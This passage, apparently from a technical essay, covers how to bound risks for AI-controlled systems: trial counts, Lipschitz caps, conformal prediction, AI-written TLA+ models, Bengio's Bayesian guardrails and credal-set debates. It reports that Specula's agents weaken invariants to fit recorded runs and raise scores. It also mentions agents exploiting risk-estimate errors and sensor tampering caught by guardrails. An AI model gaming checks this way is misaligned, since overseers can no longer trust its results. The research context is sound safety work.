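The number of regions also grows quickly with the number of variables. The temperature benchmarks divide each variable into 12 parts, so those with two, three and four variables have 144, 1,728 and 20,736 regions. Ten variables would give about 62 billion.

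Testing a system directly avoids the regions but takes many trials when the permitted risk is small. If the true chance of harm were exactly 1 in 10,000, the limit in the British programme's example, n independent trials would all pass with probability 0.9999^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. A tester therefore needs about that many trials without a failure to certify the limit at 95% confidence. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 47,000.

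Raising the confidence to 99.9% requires relatively few extra trials, for a total of about 69,000 without a failure. Certifying a stricter limit of 1 in a million requires many more, about 3 million at 95% confidence.

Each trial also has to last as long as the period in the specification. If the limit applies to a month of running a power grid, 30,000 trials take 2,500 years of operation. An interval model reduces the time needed because it can combine short transitions into long runs that nobody has observed. This works only if the model's state includes everything that affects what happens next. If it leaves out wear, for example, samples from new pumps give ranges that are wrong for old ones.

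### Why data need a cap

Suppose the temperature along a pipe must stay below 25 degrees. Two thermometers 0.1 metres apart read 20 and 22. Without further assumptions, the temperature between them could be anything, because a narrow hot spot would affect neither reading.

A Lipschitz constant rules out very narrow hot spots. If the temperature changes by at most 50 degrees per metre, then x metres from the cooler thermometer it is at most 20 + 50x, and also at most 22 + 50(0.1 − x). The two bounds meet at x = 0.07, where both are 23.5, so the pipe passes. If the temperature can change by up to 100 degrees per metre, the bounds meet at x = 0.06, where both are 26, and the same readings no longer prove that the pipe is safe. For a Lipschitz constant of L degrees per metre, the highest possible temperature between the thermometers is 21 + 0.05L, so the proof works only if L is below 80.

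The readings differ by 2 degrees over 0.1 metres, so somewhere between them the temperature changes at a rate of at least 20 degrees per metre, and the cap can't be lower than that. Data can show that a cap is too low, but not that it is high enough, because the temperature may change faster where nobody measured.

Like the modeller who chose a limit on the outdoor temperature, the engineer must choose a cap within certain bounds. It has to be at least as high as the true steepest rate, and below 80. But here more data make the choice easier. If there is a thermometer every 0.01 metres and none reads above 22, any cap below 600 is low enough to prove that the pipe is safe. An engineer with only a vague idea of the steepest possible rate can therefore choose a very cautious cap and make up for it with more measurements.

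The strongest point in favour of setting bounds from data is that it makes the bounds much easier to check. In the pendulum model, people can examine a table of four Lipschitz constants instead of about 24 million probability ranges, because DARSY calculates all the ranges from those constants and samples.

Those four numbers still have to come from somewhere. In the benchmarks they are worked out in advance, and the pendulum's equations are in the same program file. Nazeri and colleagues and Badings and colleagues describe several other sources:

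- **Known equations:** an engineer can calculate the constant directly.
- **Equations with unknown parameters:** an engineer can take the worst case over all the values the parameters might have, or rely on expert knowledge of the system.
- **A probability distribution over possible dynamics:** statistical methods can give a confidence interval for the constant.
- **Observations alone:** some methods can estimate the constant, but only if the dynamics meet further smoothness conditions.

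The last method replaces one assumption about smoothness with another. For example, a limit on how fast the slope of the temperature can change would let an engineer estimate the steepest slope from closely spaced readings, but that limit also needs a justification. An AI system could suggest a cap from what it has read about similar machines, but this helps only if the ranges language models give are wide enough.

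Some systems have no finite cap. If a valve sticks whenever the temperature passes 30 degrees, two rooms that start at 29.99 and 30.01 degrees can have very different temperatures an hour later, however close they were at the start. An engineer can model the two conditions separately, but only after learning that the valve sticks. If the engineer doesn't know about the fault and enters a cap of 0.9, DARSY produces boxes that are too small and still reports 99.9% confidence.

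### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sets a margin of error without using a cap. It takes any forecasting method, however crude, and measures its errors on past cases. Suppose an engineer has compared 99 forecasts of the room's noon temperature with the measured temperatures, and the 95th smallest error was 1.8 degrees. If tomorrow is the same kind of day as those 99, its noon temperature will be within 1.8 degrees of the forecast with probability at least 95%. This is because tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 95 of them it is at most 1.8 degrees.

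If the errors from n past cases are ranked from smallest to largest, the margin for a permitted failure rate α is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies the method to a robot that might spill a bottle. A score from past trials sets the threshold at which a backup controller takes over, so that the probability of the robot accepting an action that causes a spill is at most α.

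To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs at least 9,999 past cases. With exactly 9,999, the margin is the largest error among them. The method gives no finite margin if there are fewer. The guaranteed rate is also an average over the sets of past cases the engineer might have collected. To be 95% confident that one particular margin fails in at most 1 in 10,000 cases, the engineer needs about 30,000 past cases. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses this stricter kind of guarantee for reachable sets.

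Instead of a cap, the method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the past and future cases were equally likely to have come in any order. This allows the errors to have any distribution, but it is a strong assumption about the future. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which studies how to plan a safe path among moving agents, mentions that traffic density, visibility and social norms may change after engineers have collected their data. The old errors then no longer give a valid margin. Engineers can correct the margin if they know how much more or less likely each kind of case has become, but they have to establish that too.

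An AI system can also break the assumption by choosing its own cases. A planner that looks for the highest predicted reward may favour situations where the forecast is too optimistic. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) avoids part of this problem by calculating a reachable set for each time step under a fixed policy. Its safety bound still requires starting states to be drawn independently from one distribution.

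A conformal range may also leave out whole kinds of behaviour. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a set can contain a future result with the required probability and still differ greatly from the full reachable set. If a valve sticks on one day in 200, a 99% range for the room's temperature can leave out all of those days. Such a range is correct, but it can't support a specification that allows failure on only one day in 10,000.

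A Lipschitz constant describes the system itself, so it can give bounds for states the system rarely visits. Conformal prediction applies only to the mixture of cases that produced the data. DARSY still assumes that future random disturbances will have the same distribution as those in the samples.

### Improving a model that people already trust

AI systems could also choose the structure of a model. If people already trust a detailed model, such as a set of equations, an AI system could derive a smaller model or a tighter bound from it, and a verifier can check the result. But if the AI system has to write the detailed model itself, no proof can show that this model covers everything the real system can do.

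*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) shows why the first kind of work is safe to automate, although it doesn't use language models. The method groups the states of a model. In the running example, an electric taxi has to deliver a passenger before its battery runs out, and the full model has about 8,200 states on a 10-by-10 grid. Each probability range runs from the smallest to the largest value among the states in a group, so it is sound however the program chooses the groups. A bad choice only makes the ranges wide or leaves too many groups. Schmidt and colleagues observe that finding a good grouping is hard and depends on the subject, which makes it a suitable job for an AI system.

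*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to write rules for bounding the output of neural networks. A network is made of simple functions, and for each one a verifier needs a rule that turns a range of inputs into bounds on the output. When a model proposes a rule, a solver either proves it sound for all input ranges or finds a counterexample. If the solver finds a counterexample, a program scores how badly the rule fails and sends the counterexample back to the model.

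One test used HardSigmoid, a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as its input goes from −3 to 3. According to the paper, no sound general rule for this function existed in the paper's format. One rejected rule, for inputs between −4 and 2, gave an upper limit of −5/18 at an input of 1.5, where the true value is 3/4. GPT-5 found a sound rule without a counterexample, while GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed feedback. For functions with existing expert rules, GPT-5's rules proved the same share of test cases safe as the experts' rules. For other functions, the share ranged from about 12% to 100%, depending on the function and the network.

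The solver couldn't handle three functions (GELU, ELU and Sigmoid), so Gu and colleagues checked those rules by hand. They describe GELU as always rising, and their rule takes the output range from the two ends of the input range. But GELU falls to about −0.17 near −0.75 before it rises. For inputs between −2 and 1, the rule as described gives an output range of about −0.05 to 0.84, which leaves out the values between about −0.17 and −0.05. People missed this error in one of the few places where no machine checked the work, even though the formula is one line long and easy to plot.

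A proposal also has to be strong enough to be useful. *Quokka* (2025) asks language models for *loop invariants*, statements that stay true each time a program repeats a section of code. To prove that a variable x never equals 700, a model might propose that x always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The verifier checks whether this is true and whether it proves the goal. If it is true, x can't be 700, because 700 divides evenly by 7. The statement that x is a whole number could also be true, but like a vacuous bound, it would be useless because it doesn't rule out 700.

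The same approach works for larger systems. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on specifications of 12 real systems written in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a computer system may move from one state to the next. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best performer, proved 31 of 70 targets, or 44%. How the agents chose invariants and divided them into smaller ones strongly affected how hard the proofs were. The proof checker rejects failed attempts, so people can let an AI system they don't trust try as often as they like.

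### AI-written models of real systems

The detailed model is harder to check. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) asked four language models to write TLA+ models of how 11 systems behave, given each system's source code. The benchmark checks whether each TLA+ model is valid, runs, and has the properties the system should have. It also runs the real system, records the system's behavior, and checks whether each recording is a possible path through the model. This last check, called *conformance*, tests whether the model is sound.

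On a spinlock, a simple device that stops two parts of a program from using the same data at once, the models scored 80% to 100% for conformance. Etcd Raft, which keeps several computers in agreement about a shared record, was much harder. Only models written by Claude Sonnet 4 reached the conformance check, and the better one scored 15%, matching few of the system's actions. Yet it satisfied 92% of the required properties, so anyone who looked only at the verification results might have thought the system was nearly proved correct.

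The language models date from mid-2025, so newer ones would probably score higher. Even a perfect score would mean only that the world model allowed every recorded run. For software, one could in principle also prove that the model covers everything the source code allows, but a hospital or a power grid has no source code to check the model against.

People also did a lot of the work in SysMoBench. They listed the actions that each model had to include and the details it should leave out, wrote templates for the required properties, and added code to record what the systems did. Preparing Etcd Raft took one researcher four days. The recordings limit what the test can find, so a model that omits a kind of event nobody recorded can still get full marks.

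*Specula* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that write and test such models, found that AI-written models often leave out important behaviour and also allow states that the real system never reaches. These models are both unsound and loose, so a loose model is not necessarily sound. For well-known protocols, agents often used textbook invariants even where the engineers had deliberately designed the system differently.

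Automatic tests can also encourage the wrong changes. When *Specula*'s agents are rewarded for matching recorded runs, they may weaken invariants or alter the model to fit those runs. More recordings satisfy a weaker invariant, so the test score improves even though the model rules out less of the system's possible behavior. *TLA-Prover* (2026) warns of a similar risk in training language models for formal verification.

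High scores may also partly reflect memorization. *ALIAS* (2026) notes that some benchmarks take their TLA+ tasks from public repositories, which may have been in language models' training data. The supply is small, and one benchmark had only 1,614 candidate specifications from 13 repositories. *ALIAS* tests for memorization using 111 tasks with renamed copies. Memorization matters for world models because a model of a new factory or an unfamiliar disease won't be in the training data.

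*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes using AI-written models in domains other than software. A language model would turn an agent's observations into a program for PRISM, a tool that analyses probabilistic models. A verifier would check the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program. In one example, a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it and the robot has never seen one there.

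Checking the program against the specification won't reveal the forklifts, because the program doesn't contain them. Delgrange proposes tracking how much data supports each part of the model and marking the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data. This catches gaps in places the robot has rarely visited. It works less well if the forklifts come only at night and all the data come from daytime, unless the model includes the time of day.

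AI systems may still become very useful for finding such omissions. They could read thousands of accident reports, compare a model with the manuals of every machine in a building, and suggest causes that the engineers had forgotten. These are easy to add, and including them as extra possibilities can only make the model more cautious. But if the AI system finds no missing causes, there may still be some. It is safe to let an untrusted AI system submit a proof because a checker will catch any false step, but no comparable check will catch a cause that the system leaves out of a world model.

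## The case for weighing models by probability instead of taking the worst case

A worst-case proof fails if even one distribution in the credal set makes harm likely, however strongly the evidence favours the others. Each far-fetched possibility a cautious engineer adds can therefore block a useful action. The alternative is to give every candidate model a probability, update these probabilities as data come in, and give improbable models less weight.

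### Three theories about an alloy

Suppose an AI system proposes to raise the pressure in pipes made of a new alloy, and three theories about the alloy fit the data so far. A theory's *prior weight* is its probability before seeing the data, and its *posterior weight* is its probability given the data.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alloy has no weakness | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
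| It corrodes slowly | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| It cracks under pressure | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, 0.0077. The worst case is 0.5. A compromise is to drop every theory below some cut-off weight and take the highest probability of harm among the rest. With a cut-off of 0.05 this gives 0.02, but with a cut-off of 0.005 it gives 0.5. If the specification caps the probability of harm at 0.01, the action passes only under averaging.

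Suppose the weights are accurate, so that theories with a weight of 1% are true about 1% of the time. Then about 0.77% of decisions like this one lead to harm, and a worst-case verifier would block about 129 harmless decisions for every harmful one.

But the average doesn't show how the harms cluster. If operators raise the pressure in a million of these pipes, the expected number of failures is 7,700, but the actual number would be about 1,000, 20,000 or 500,000, depending on which of the three theories is true. Anyone who accepts the average is therefore accepting a 1% chance of about half a million failures.

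### A plausible but cautious theory

Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher, has worked on ways to use such weights in a *guardrail*, a program that can reject an AI system's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts is a safe upper bound on the true probability. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the guardrail can look for one that is both plausible and cautious.

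Each theory assigns probabilities to what the AI system may observe. By Bayes' rule, a theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the data. Harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't.

The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. Call this theory c and the true theory t. With enough data, the true theory becomes the heaviest and stays so. Two facts then hold:

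weight(c) × harm(c) ≥ weight(t) × harm(t)

weight(c) ≤ weight(t)

It follows that harm(c) ≥ harm(t), so the cautious theory's figure is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

For the alloy, the largest product is 0.005, so the guardrail picks the third theory and the bound is 50%, the same as the worst case. But if more data shift the weights to 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001, the first theory has the largest product and the bound drops to 0.1%. If the alloy does crack under pressure, that bound is false. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees a valid bound only after an unspecified number of observations.

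An AI system's own actions affect what it observes, so its observations are rarely independent. The second theorem drops that assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds at every moment, provided that

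α < δ × the true theory's prior weight

The proof uses the fact that data rarely reduce the true theory's weight by much. The probability that the theory's posterior weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.

Suppose the three theories about the alloy began with equal prior weights of 1/3, and an engineer sets α just below its limit:

| Confidence | Limit on α | Theories kept | Bound on harm |
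|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1 | The first | 0.1% |
| 95% | 0.0167 | The first two | 2% |
| 99% | 0.0033 | All three | 50% |

The action meets the 1% cap only if the engineer accepts about 70% confidence. A weaker theorem in the paper keeps every theory and divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior weight. This gives a bound of 30% at 95% confidence and a vacuous 150% at 99%.

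Both theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list, and the second also requires a lower limit on that theory's prior weight. If the true theory is missing, independent data favour the theories closest to it overall, which may be accurate about ordinary days but wrong about a rare disaster.

Taking the maximum has one advantage over averaging that doesn't depend on choosing the right weights. Suppose one theory counts harm when it happens and another counts it when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, no observation can distinguish them. A guardrail with a small enough α will very probably keep both theories. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

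### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten features, and its average reward is the number of those features that also appear on a hidden list. The guardrails start with 1,024 equally weighted theories, one for each possible list. A reward above a set level makes the machine explode and ends the game, which otherwise lasts 25 turns. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

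Over 10,000 games, a guardrail that averaged over the theories prevented every explosion when the permitted risk per action was small, but allowed many at higher limits. Even a guardrail given the true theory often failed with a 10% limit, because the limit applied to each action and not to the whole game. Over 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The performance of the guardrail from the second theorem depended heavily on α. It rejected few actions when α was near 1, and explosions were common, while near zero it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. In between, it did about as well as averaging, and sometimes worse on both reward and explosions. A 95% guarantee with 1,024 equally likely theories requires α below about 0.00005, which makes the guardrail extremely cautious.

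The experiment also showed that the bound held more often than the theorem guaranteed. With a large α, however, it usually failed for actions with a true 50% chance of harm, because the guardrail underestimated their risk, while it usually overestimated the risk of harmless actions. The paper leaves open how to limit this overcaution and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

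### Scientist AI

Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes a list of all possible computer programs, so that the true theory is on it. Each extra bit in a program's description halves its prior weight. A true theory that takes 20 bits more to describe than a simple rival therefore starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight, and α has to shrink in proportion to keep the same confidence. If the truth is complicated, the guardrail has to be very cautious or its guarantee will be weak.

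No computer can weigh every program, so a neural network would approximate the posterior. Bengio isn't very worried about the network including false theories, because they only make the guardrail more cautious. The serious danger is that the network misses a plausible theory. Sampling won't reveal that theory, because the network gives it almost no weight. Bengio suggests training on the whole scientific literature, so that the network would miss only theories that people also miss.

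*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal into a safety argument. Its Predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The training data present most texts as claims somebody made, so the Predictor has to estimate separately whether each claim is true. Developers must never reward it for the effects of its answers. The aim is a system that can forecast what agents will do without having goals of its own. However, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics could help build an agent.

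The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. Suppose leaving the pressure in the pipes alone carries a 0.1% risk. Raising the pressure then multiplies the odds of harm by almost eight, and the guardrail rejects the action if its limit is below that ratio. Unlike the 2024 guardrail, this one uses the average over theories, with a margin for errors in approximating that average.

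The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper doesn't measure either number, but it argues that both are small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers and nothing in the training rewards coordination.

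This addresses a Predictor that departs from the posterior, but the posterior itself can be wrong. If the alloy cracks under pressure, a perfect Predictor with the weights in the table would still report a 0.77% risk. Whether the data are good enough for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". The argument also assumes that every future event follows a causal mechanism that some past event also followed.

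*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes bringing credal sets back into this design. One reason is that a forecast can change what it predicts. If investors read an AI system's forecast for a startup, either a 10% or a 90% chance of success may become correct once the system announces it. A system that can choose between them has power over the outcome. Heitzig would have it report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. In a numerical example, one rule gives a set from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus a few isolated values up to 0.40, while a rule that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives 0.10 to 0.90. Someone still has to choose the rule, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision".

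Heitzig also suggests comparing the upper probability of harm with the limit, so that the guardrail can deploy, abstain or defer. For the pipes, the probability of harm ranges from 0.1% to 50% across the theories. A 1% limit falls inside that range, so the guardrail could refer the decision to people.

### ARIA's wider aims

Dalrymple's revised 2024 thesis for the British programme added the aim of training AI systems to estimate conditional probabilities relative to a world model. It describes this part of the programme as "now broadened beyond sound bounds". The thesis accepts estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" if developers also use adversarial training, which means searching for cases where an estimate is wrong and training on them.

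An asymptotic guarantee means that the error shrinks towards zero as computing power or data increases, but it may not limit the error at any particular time. The true risk could be 5% when the reported risk is 0.5%. Adversarial training can find such errors but can't prove none remain. This work was part of the award that ARIA cancelled in 2025.

Weights and proofs can also be combined. Bengio's essay describes an approach, credited to Dalrymple, that uses a neural network to construct a proof that no theory's weight multiplied by its harm exceeds a threshold. The verifier would check this bound over the whole list of theories, but the proof would depend on the weights being right.

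### Should probabilities be sharp?

Philosophers have debated whether a perfectly rational agent can have a credal set or must have a single, *sharp* probability for every event. Defenders of credal sets point to the difference between a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias. A Bayesian may give heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases, whereas a credal set gives 1/2 for the first and anything from 0 to 1 for the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a Bayesian reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. After one toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss stays at 1/2 for the fair coin but rises to 2/3 for the unknown coin, if the Bayesian started with a uniform prior over its bias.

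Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that credal sets lead to bad choices. Suppose your probability for rain tomorrow spans 10% to 80%, and somebody offers you two bets in quick succession:

- **Bet A:** you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Anyone with a sharp probability accepts at least one, because Bet A is favourable below 60% and Bet B is favourable above 40%. But if you judge each bet by its worst case, you refuse both, because Bet A has an expected loss of $5 (at 80%) and Bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 (at 10%).

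One could evaluate bets using the middle of the range, 45%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. He argues that if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to make a ticket that pays $100 if it rains worth exactly $45.

An agent can escape the problem by applying the worst-case rule to the whole plan, since "accept both" guarantees $5 and "refuse both" guarantees nothing. Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* defends the worst-case rule against Elga, and Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also rejects Elga's argument. According to the encyclopedia, Elga has acknowledged that some rules for credal sets do forbid refusing both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong.

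These replies work for an agent that plans ahead, but a verifier that checks one action at a time can still make the mistake. It may refuse to turn on a heater because the room could get too hot, and refuse to open a vent because the room could get too cold, even if doing both would be safe. Checking whole plans avoids this but takes more computation.

### News that widens a bound

Take a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of heads, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody tosses both and tells you only that they match. The chance of two heads was q/2 and the chance of two tails was (1 − q)/2, so the chance of a match was 1/2. The probability that the first coin landed heads is now

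(q/2) ÷ (1/2) = q

Suppose you toss a fair coin and a second coin whose probability of heads, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. If you then learn only that the coins match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads changes from 1/2 to q. If you learn that they differ, it changes to 1 − q, which covers the same range. You know in advance that either piece of news will widen your precise estimate to the full range from 0 to 1, an effect called *dilation*. The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that this is irrational, because your present belief should already reflect what you expect to believe later.

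In his reply, James Joyce treats a credal set as a committee in which each member has a definite opinion about q, the probability that the second coin lands heads. A member who thinks q is 90% is right to treat a match as strong evidence that the first coin landed heads too. A match is irrelevant only to a member who thinks q is 1/2. The members therefore end up disagreeing about the first coin because they disagree about the second, though none of them has reasoned badly. According to the encyclopedia, the sets after a match and after a mismatch are also different, even though their ranges are the same. The member who thinks q is 90% gives the first coin a 90% probability of heads after a match and 10% after a mismatch.

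This defends the logic well, but the practical problem remains. If heads on the first coin stands for harm and the cap is 60%, the action passes before the news and fails after it, whatever the news is. An engineer could therefore make a plan pass by disconnecting a sensor. A Bayesian with a symmetrical prior keeps the probability of harm at 1/2 throughout, but only because biases towards heads and tails are equally likely under that prior.

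Dilation is less severe when the set is smaller. If q lies between 0.4 and 0.7, a match widens the first coin's range only to that interval. An agent can also commit to a plan before it sees the evidence, as in infra-Bayesian updating.

### Priors that never learn

A credal set can also be so wide that evidence doesn't narrow it, a problem called *belief inertia*. Suppose the prior probability of a hypothesis can be anything from 0 to 1, and then you see evidence that is 99 times as likely if the hypothesis is true. A prior of 1% rises to 50%, but a prior of 0.01% rises only to about 1%. For any posterior probability, some prior leads to it, so the range is still 0 to 1, and more evidence doesn't narrow it.

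Peter Walley accepted that a completely vacuous prior gives a vacuous result, but noted that priors close to vacuous can still learn. Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* shows how. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, gives a formula that covers the case with two outcomes. After h heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

(h + λγ) ÷ (n + λ)

Here γ is the prior probability of heads, and λ determines how much weight the prior has relative to the evidence. Walley's model fixes λ and lets γ take every value between 0 and 1. The probability then ranges from h/(n + λ) to (h + λ)/(n + λ). With λ at 2, the range before any tosses is 0 to 1. After 7 heads in 10 tosses it is about 0.58 to 0.75, and after 70 in 100 it is about 0.69 to 0.71.

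The model avoids inertia by excluding priors that respond too slowly to evidence. Without a limit on λ, the range would stay at 0 to 1 however much evidence came in. Bradley suggests that the speed of learning is arguably a matter of "epistemic taste", but the choice of λ can decide whether a machine meets its safety specification. Suppose a machine has had no failures in 1,000 trials and the specification allows a 0.1% chance of failure. The upper probability of failure is λ/(1,000 + λ), so the machine just passes if λ is 1 and fails if λ is 2. A standard 95% confidence limit of about 0.3% corresponds to a λ of 3.

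The encyclopedia mentions another way to escape inertia: discarding priors under which the evidence was extremely improbable. This resembles the guardrail's cut-off α, which somebody also has to set. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a more general difficulty. Many philosophers adopted credal sets so that beliefs would reflect only the evidence, but the ways of escaping inertia seem to make beliefs depend on something else as well.

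### A prior or the edge of a set

Averaging still requires judgements about improbable theories. In the alloy example, the third theory has only 1% of the weight but contributes about 65% of the average risk. If its prior weight were about 1.5 times as high relative to the others, the average risk would exceed the 1% limit and the action would be rejected. The engineer therefore has to estimate that prior weight to within about 50%, even though the data have rarely tested the theory. Taking the worst case gives a risk of 50% whatever the theory's weight, so the engineer only has to decide whether the theory belongs in the set.

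Having no information about a quantity doesn't determine which prior to use. Bradley discusses a puzzle from Bas van Fraassen about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. If every side length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is at most 1 metre is 1/2. If every face area up to 4 square metres is equally likely, that chance is 1/4. An engineer with no other information has no reason to prefer either description. A credal set can contain both priors.

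The prior must also include the true theory. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to allow for theories it leaves out: give a fitted distribution a weight of 1 − ε and give the remaining ε to any distribution at all. For the alloy, this raises the upper probability of harm to 0.0077(1 − ε) + ε, which stays within the 1% limit only if ε is below about 0.0023. The engineer therefore has to be more than 99.7% sure that the three theories leave out nothing important.

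Taking the worst case over a set of distributions can go wrong just as easily. Another method in the same paper builds a credal set from several training sets. Each outcome's lower probability is its smallest share in any training set where it occurs. In the paper's example, the first training set has three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second has six 5s and two 6s. The lower probabilities for 4 and 6 are 1/3 and 1/4, which leaves at most about 42% for 5. But 5 makes up 75% of the second training set, so if 5 stood for harm, its upper probability would be well below a rate already seen in the data.

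Weights are easier to justify for frequent events with long records, where data can correct a poor prior. For a rare catastrophe, the figure depends mainly on theories that the data have hardly tested, and an engineer may find it easier to defend including a theory than giving it a weight of 1% instead of 2%. But if theories are included without weights, a single theory like the third one blocks the action until somebody finds enough evidence to exclude it.

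## Evidence on whether bounds meant to be conservative really hold

Taking the worst case protects people only if the model includes the real worst case. Ammann argues that this is easier to arrange than a good prediction, starting from the logical point that "below 50 degrees" is true whenever "21 degrees" is. But engineers rarely get a bound by loosening a forecast they already trust. They usually put pessimistic inputs through a calculation and expect a pessimistic answer, though even a careful engineer can get an optimistic one this way.

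### Pessimistic inputs and missing causes

A pessimistic input guarantees a pessimistic output only if raising the input never lowers the output. The heated room with a thermostat does not meet this condition, because the thermostat keeps the heater off whenever it is above 20 degrees outside. An engineer looking for the room's highest temperature might assume the town's hottest summer weather, 35 degrees. The heater is then off, the room settles at the outside temperature, and equipment that fails at 45 degrees looks safe. But when it is 20 degrees outside, the heater can run at full power and warm the room to 48 degrees.

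The engineer's mistake was to calculate with one extreme value. Carrying the whole range of outdoor temperatures through the calculation gives a range that includes 48 degrees, though it may also include temperatures the room can't reach. The faulty GELU rule described earlier has the same flaw, because it uses only the two ends of the input range. Checking every combination of high and low values is impractical with many inputs, since twenty inputs have about a million combinations. Those checks would also miss the worst case if it involves a value in the middle, as it may.

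A model can also leave out a route to harm, and widening the ranges for the routes it includes may not fix the bound. Suppose the engineers of the cooling pump, with its three states Normal, Strained and Failed, believe that pumps fail only through wear, so their model has no direct step from Normal to Failed. But a power surge wrecks a pump in any condition, and there is a 4% chance of a surge on any day. The engineers widen the ranges for the steps from Normal to Strained and from Strained to Failed as far as possible, from 0 to 1. For a pump that starts in Normal, the model still gives a zero probability of failure on the first day, when the true figure is 4%. Over two days, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 1, which is true but uninformative.

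The original model did include the direct step, with a range from 0 to 0.01, and its upper probability of failure within three days was 5.85%. One pump that fitted the model's ranges had a true probability of only about 0.4%. With surges, that pump would fail within three days about 12% of the time, above the specification's 10%. Raising the upper end of the direct step's range from 0.01 to 0.04 makes the model sound again for this pump. The upper probability becomes 13%, and the verifier correctly rejects the pump. But only somebody who had thought of surges, or of sudden failures in general, would know which number to raise.

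Adding a spare pump makes the omission more serious. If two pumps failed independently, the chance that both failed within three days would be at most 0.0585², or about 0.3%. But a single surge destroys both pumps, so the true chance is at least 11.5%. Reliability engineers call such an event a *common cause*.

### Software that must finish on time

The one-way condition has a well-documented history in software timing. A program that controls a car's brakes has to finish before a deadline, so engineers want an upper bound on its running time, known as the *worst-case execution time*. Much of the uncertainty comes from the *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If the data the processor needs aren't in the cache, which is called a *cache miss*, it has to fetch them from the slower main memory.

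*Timing Anomalies in Dynamically Scheduled Microprocessors* (Lundqvist and Stenström, 1999) showed that on processors that decide the order of instructions as they run, a cache miss can make the whole program finish sooner than a hit would. Analysts had treated a miss as the cautious assumption wherever they couldn't tell which would happen, but on these processors it can make their estimate of the longest running time too low.

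A simplified example shows how. Instruction A loads some data, and B needs the result. C doesn't depend on either, but it uses the same part of the processor as B. If B and C are both ready, B goes first because it comes earlier in the program. D needs the result of C and takes a long time in another part of the processor. The table gives the clock cycles during which each instruction runs:

| Instruction | A's data are in the cache | A's data are in main memory |
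|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 2 | 0 to 8 |
| B (takes 3 cycles) | 2 to 5 | 8 to 11 |
| C (ready at cycle 2, takes 1) | 5 to 6 | 2 to 3 |
| D (takes 8) | 6 to 14 | 3 to 11 |
| Program finishes | 14 | 11 |

With the fast load, B is ready early enough to delay C, so D starts late. With the slow load, C and D run while B waits. An analyst who assumed the slow load, a cache miss, would report a bound of 11 cycles, but the program could take 14.

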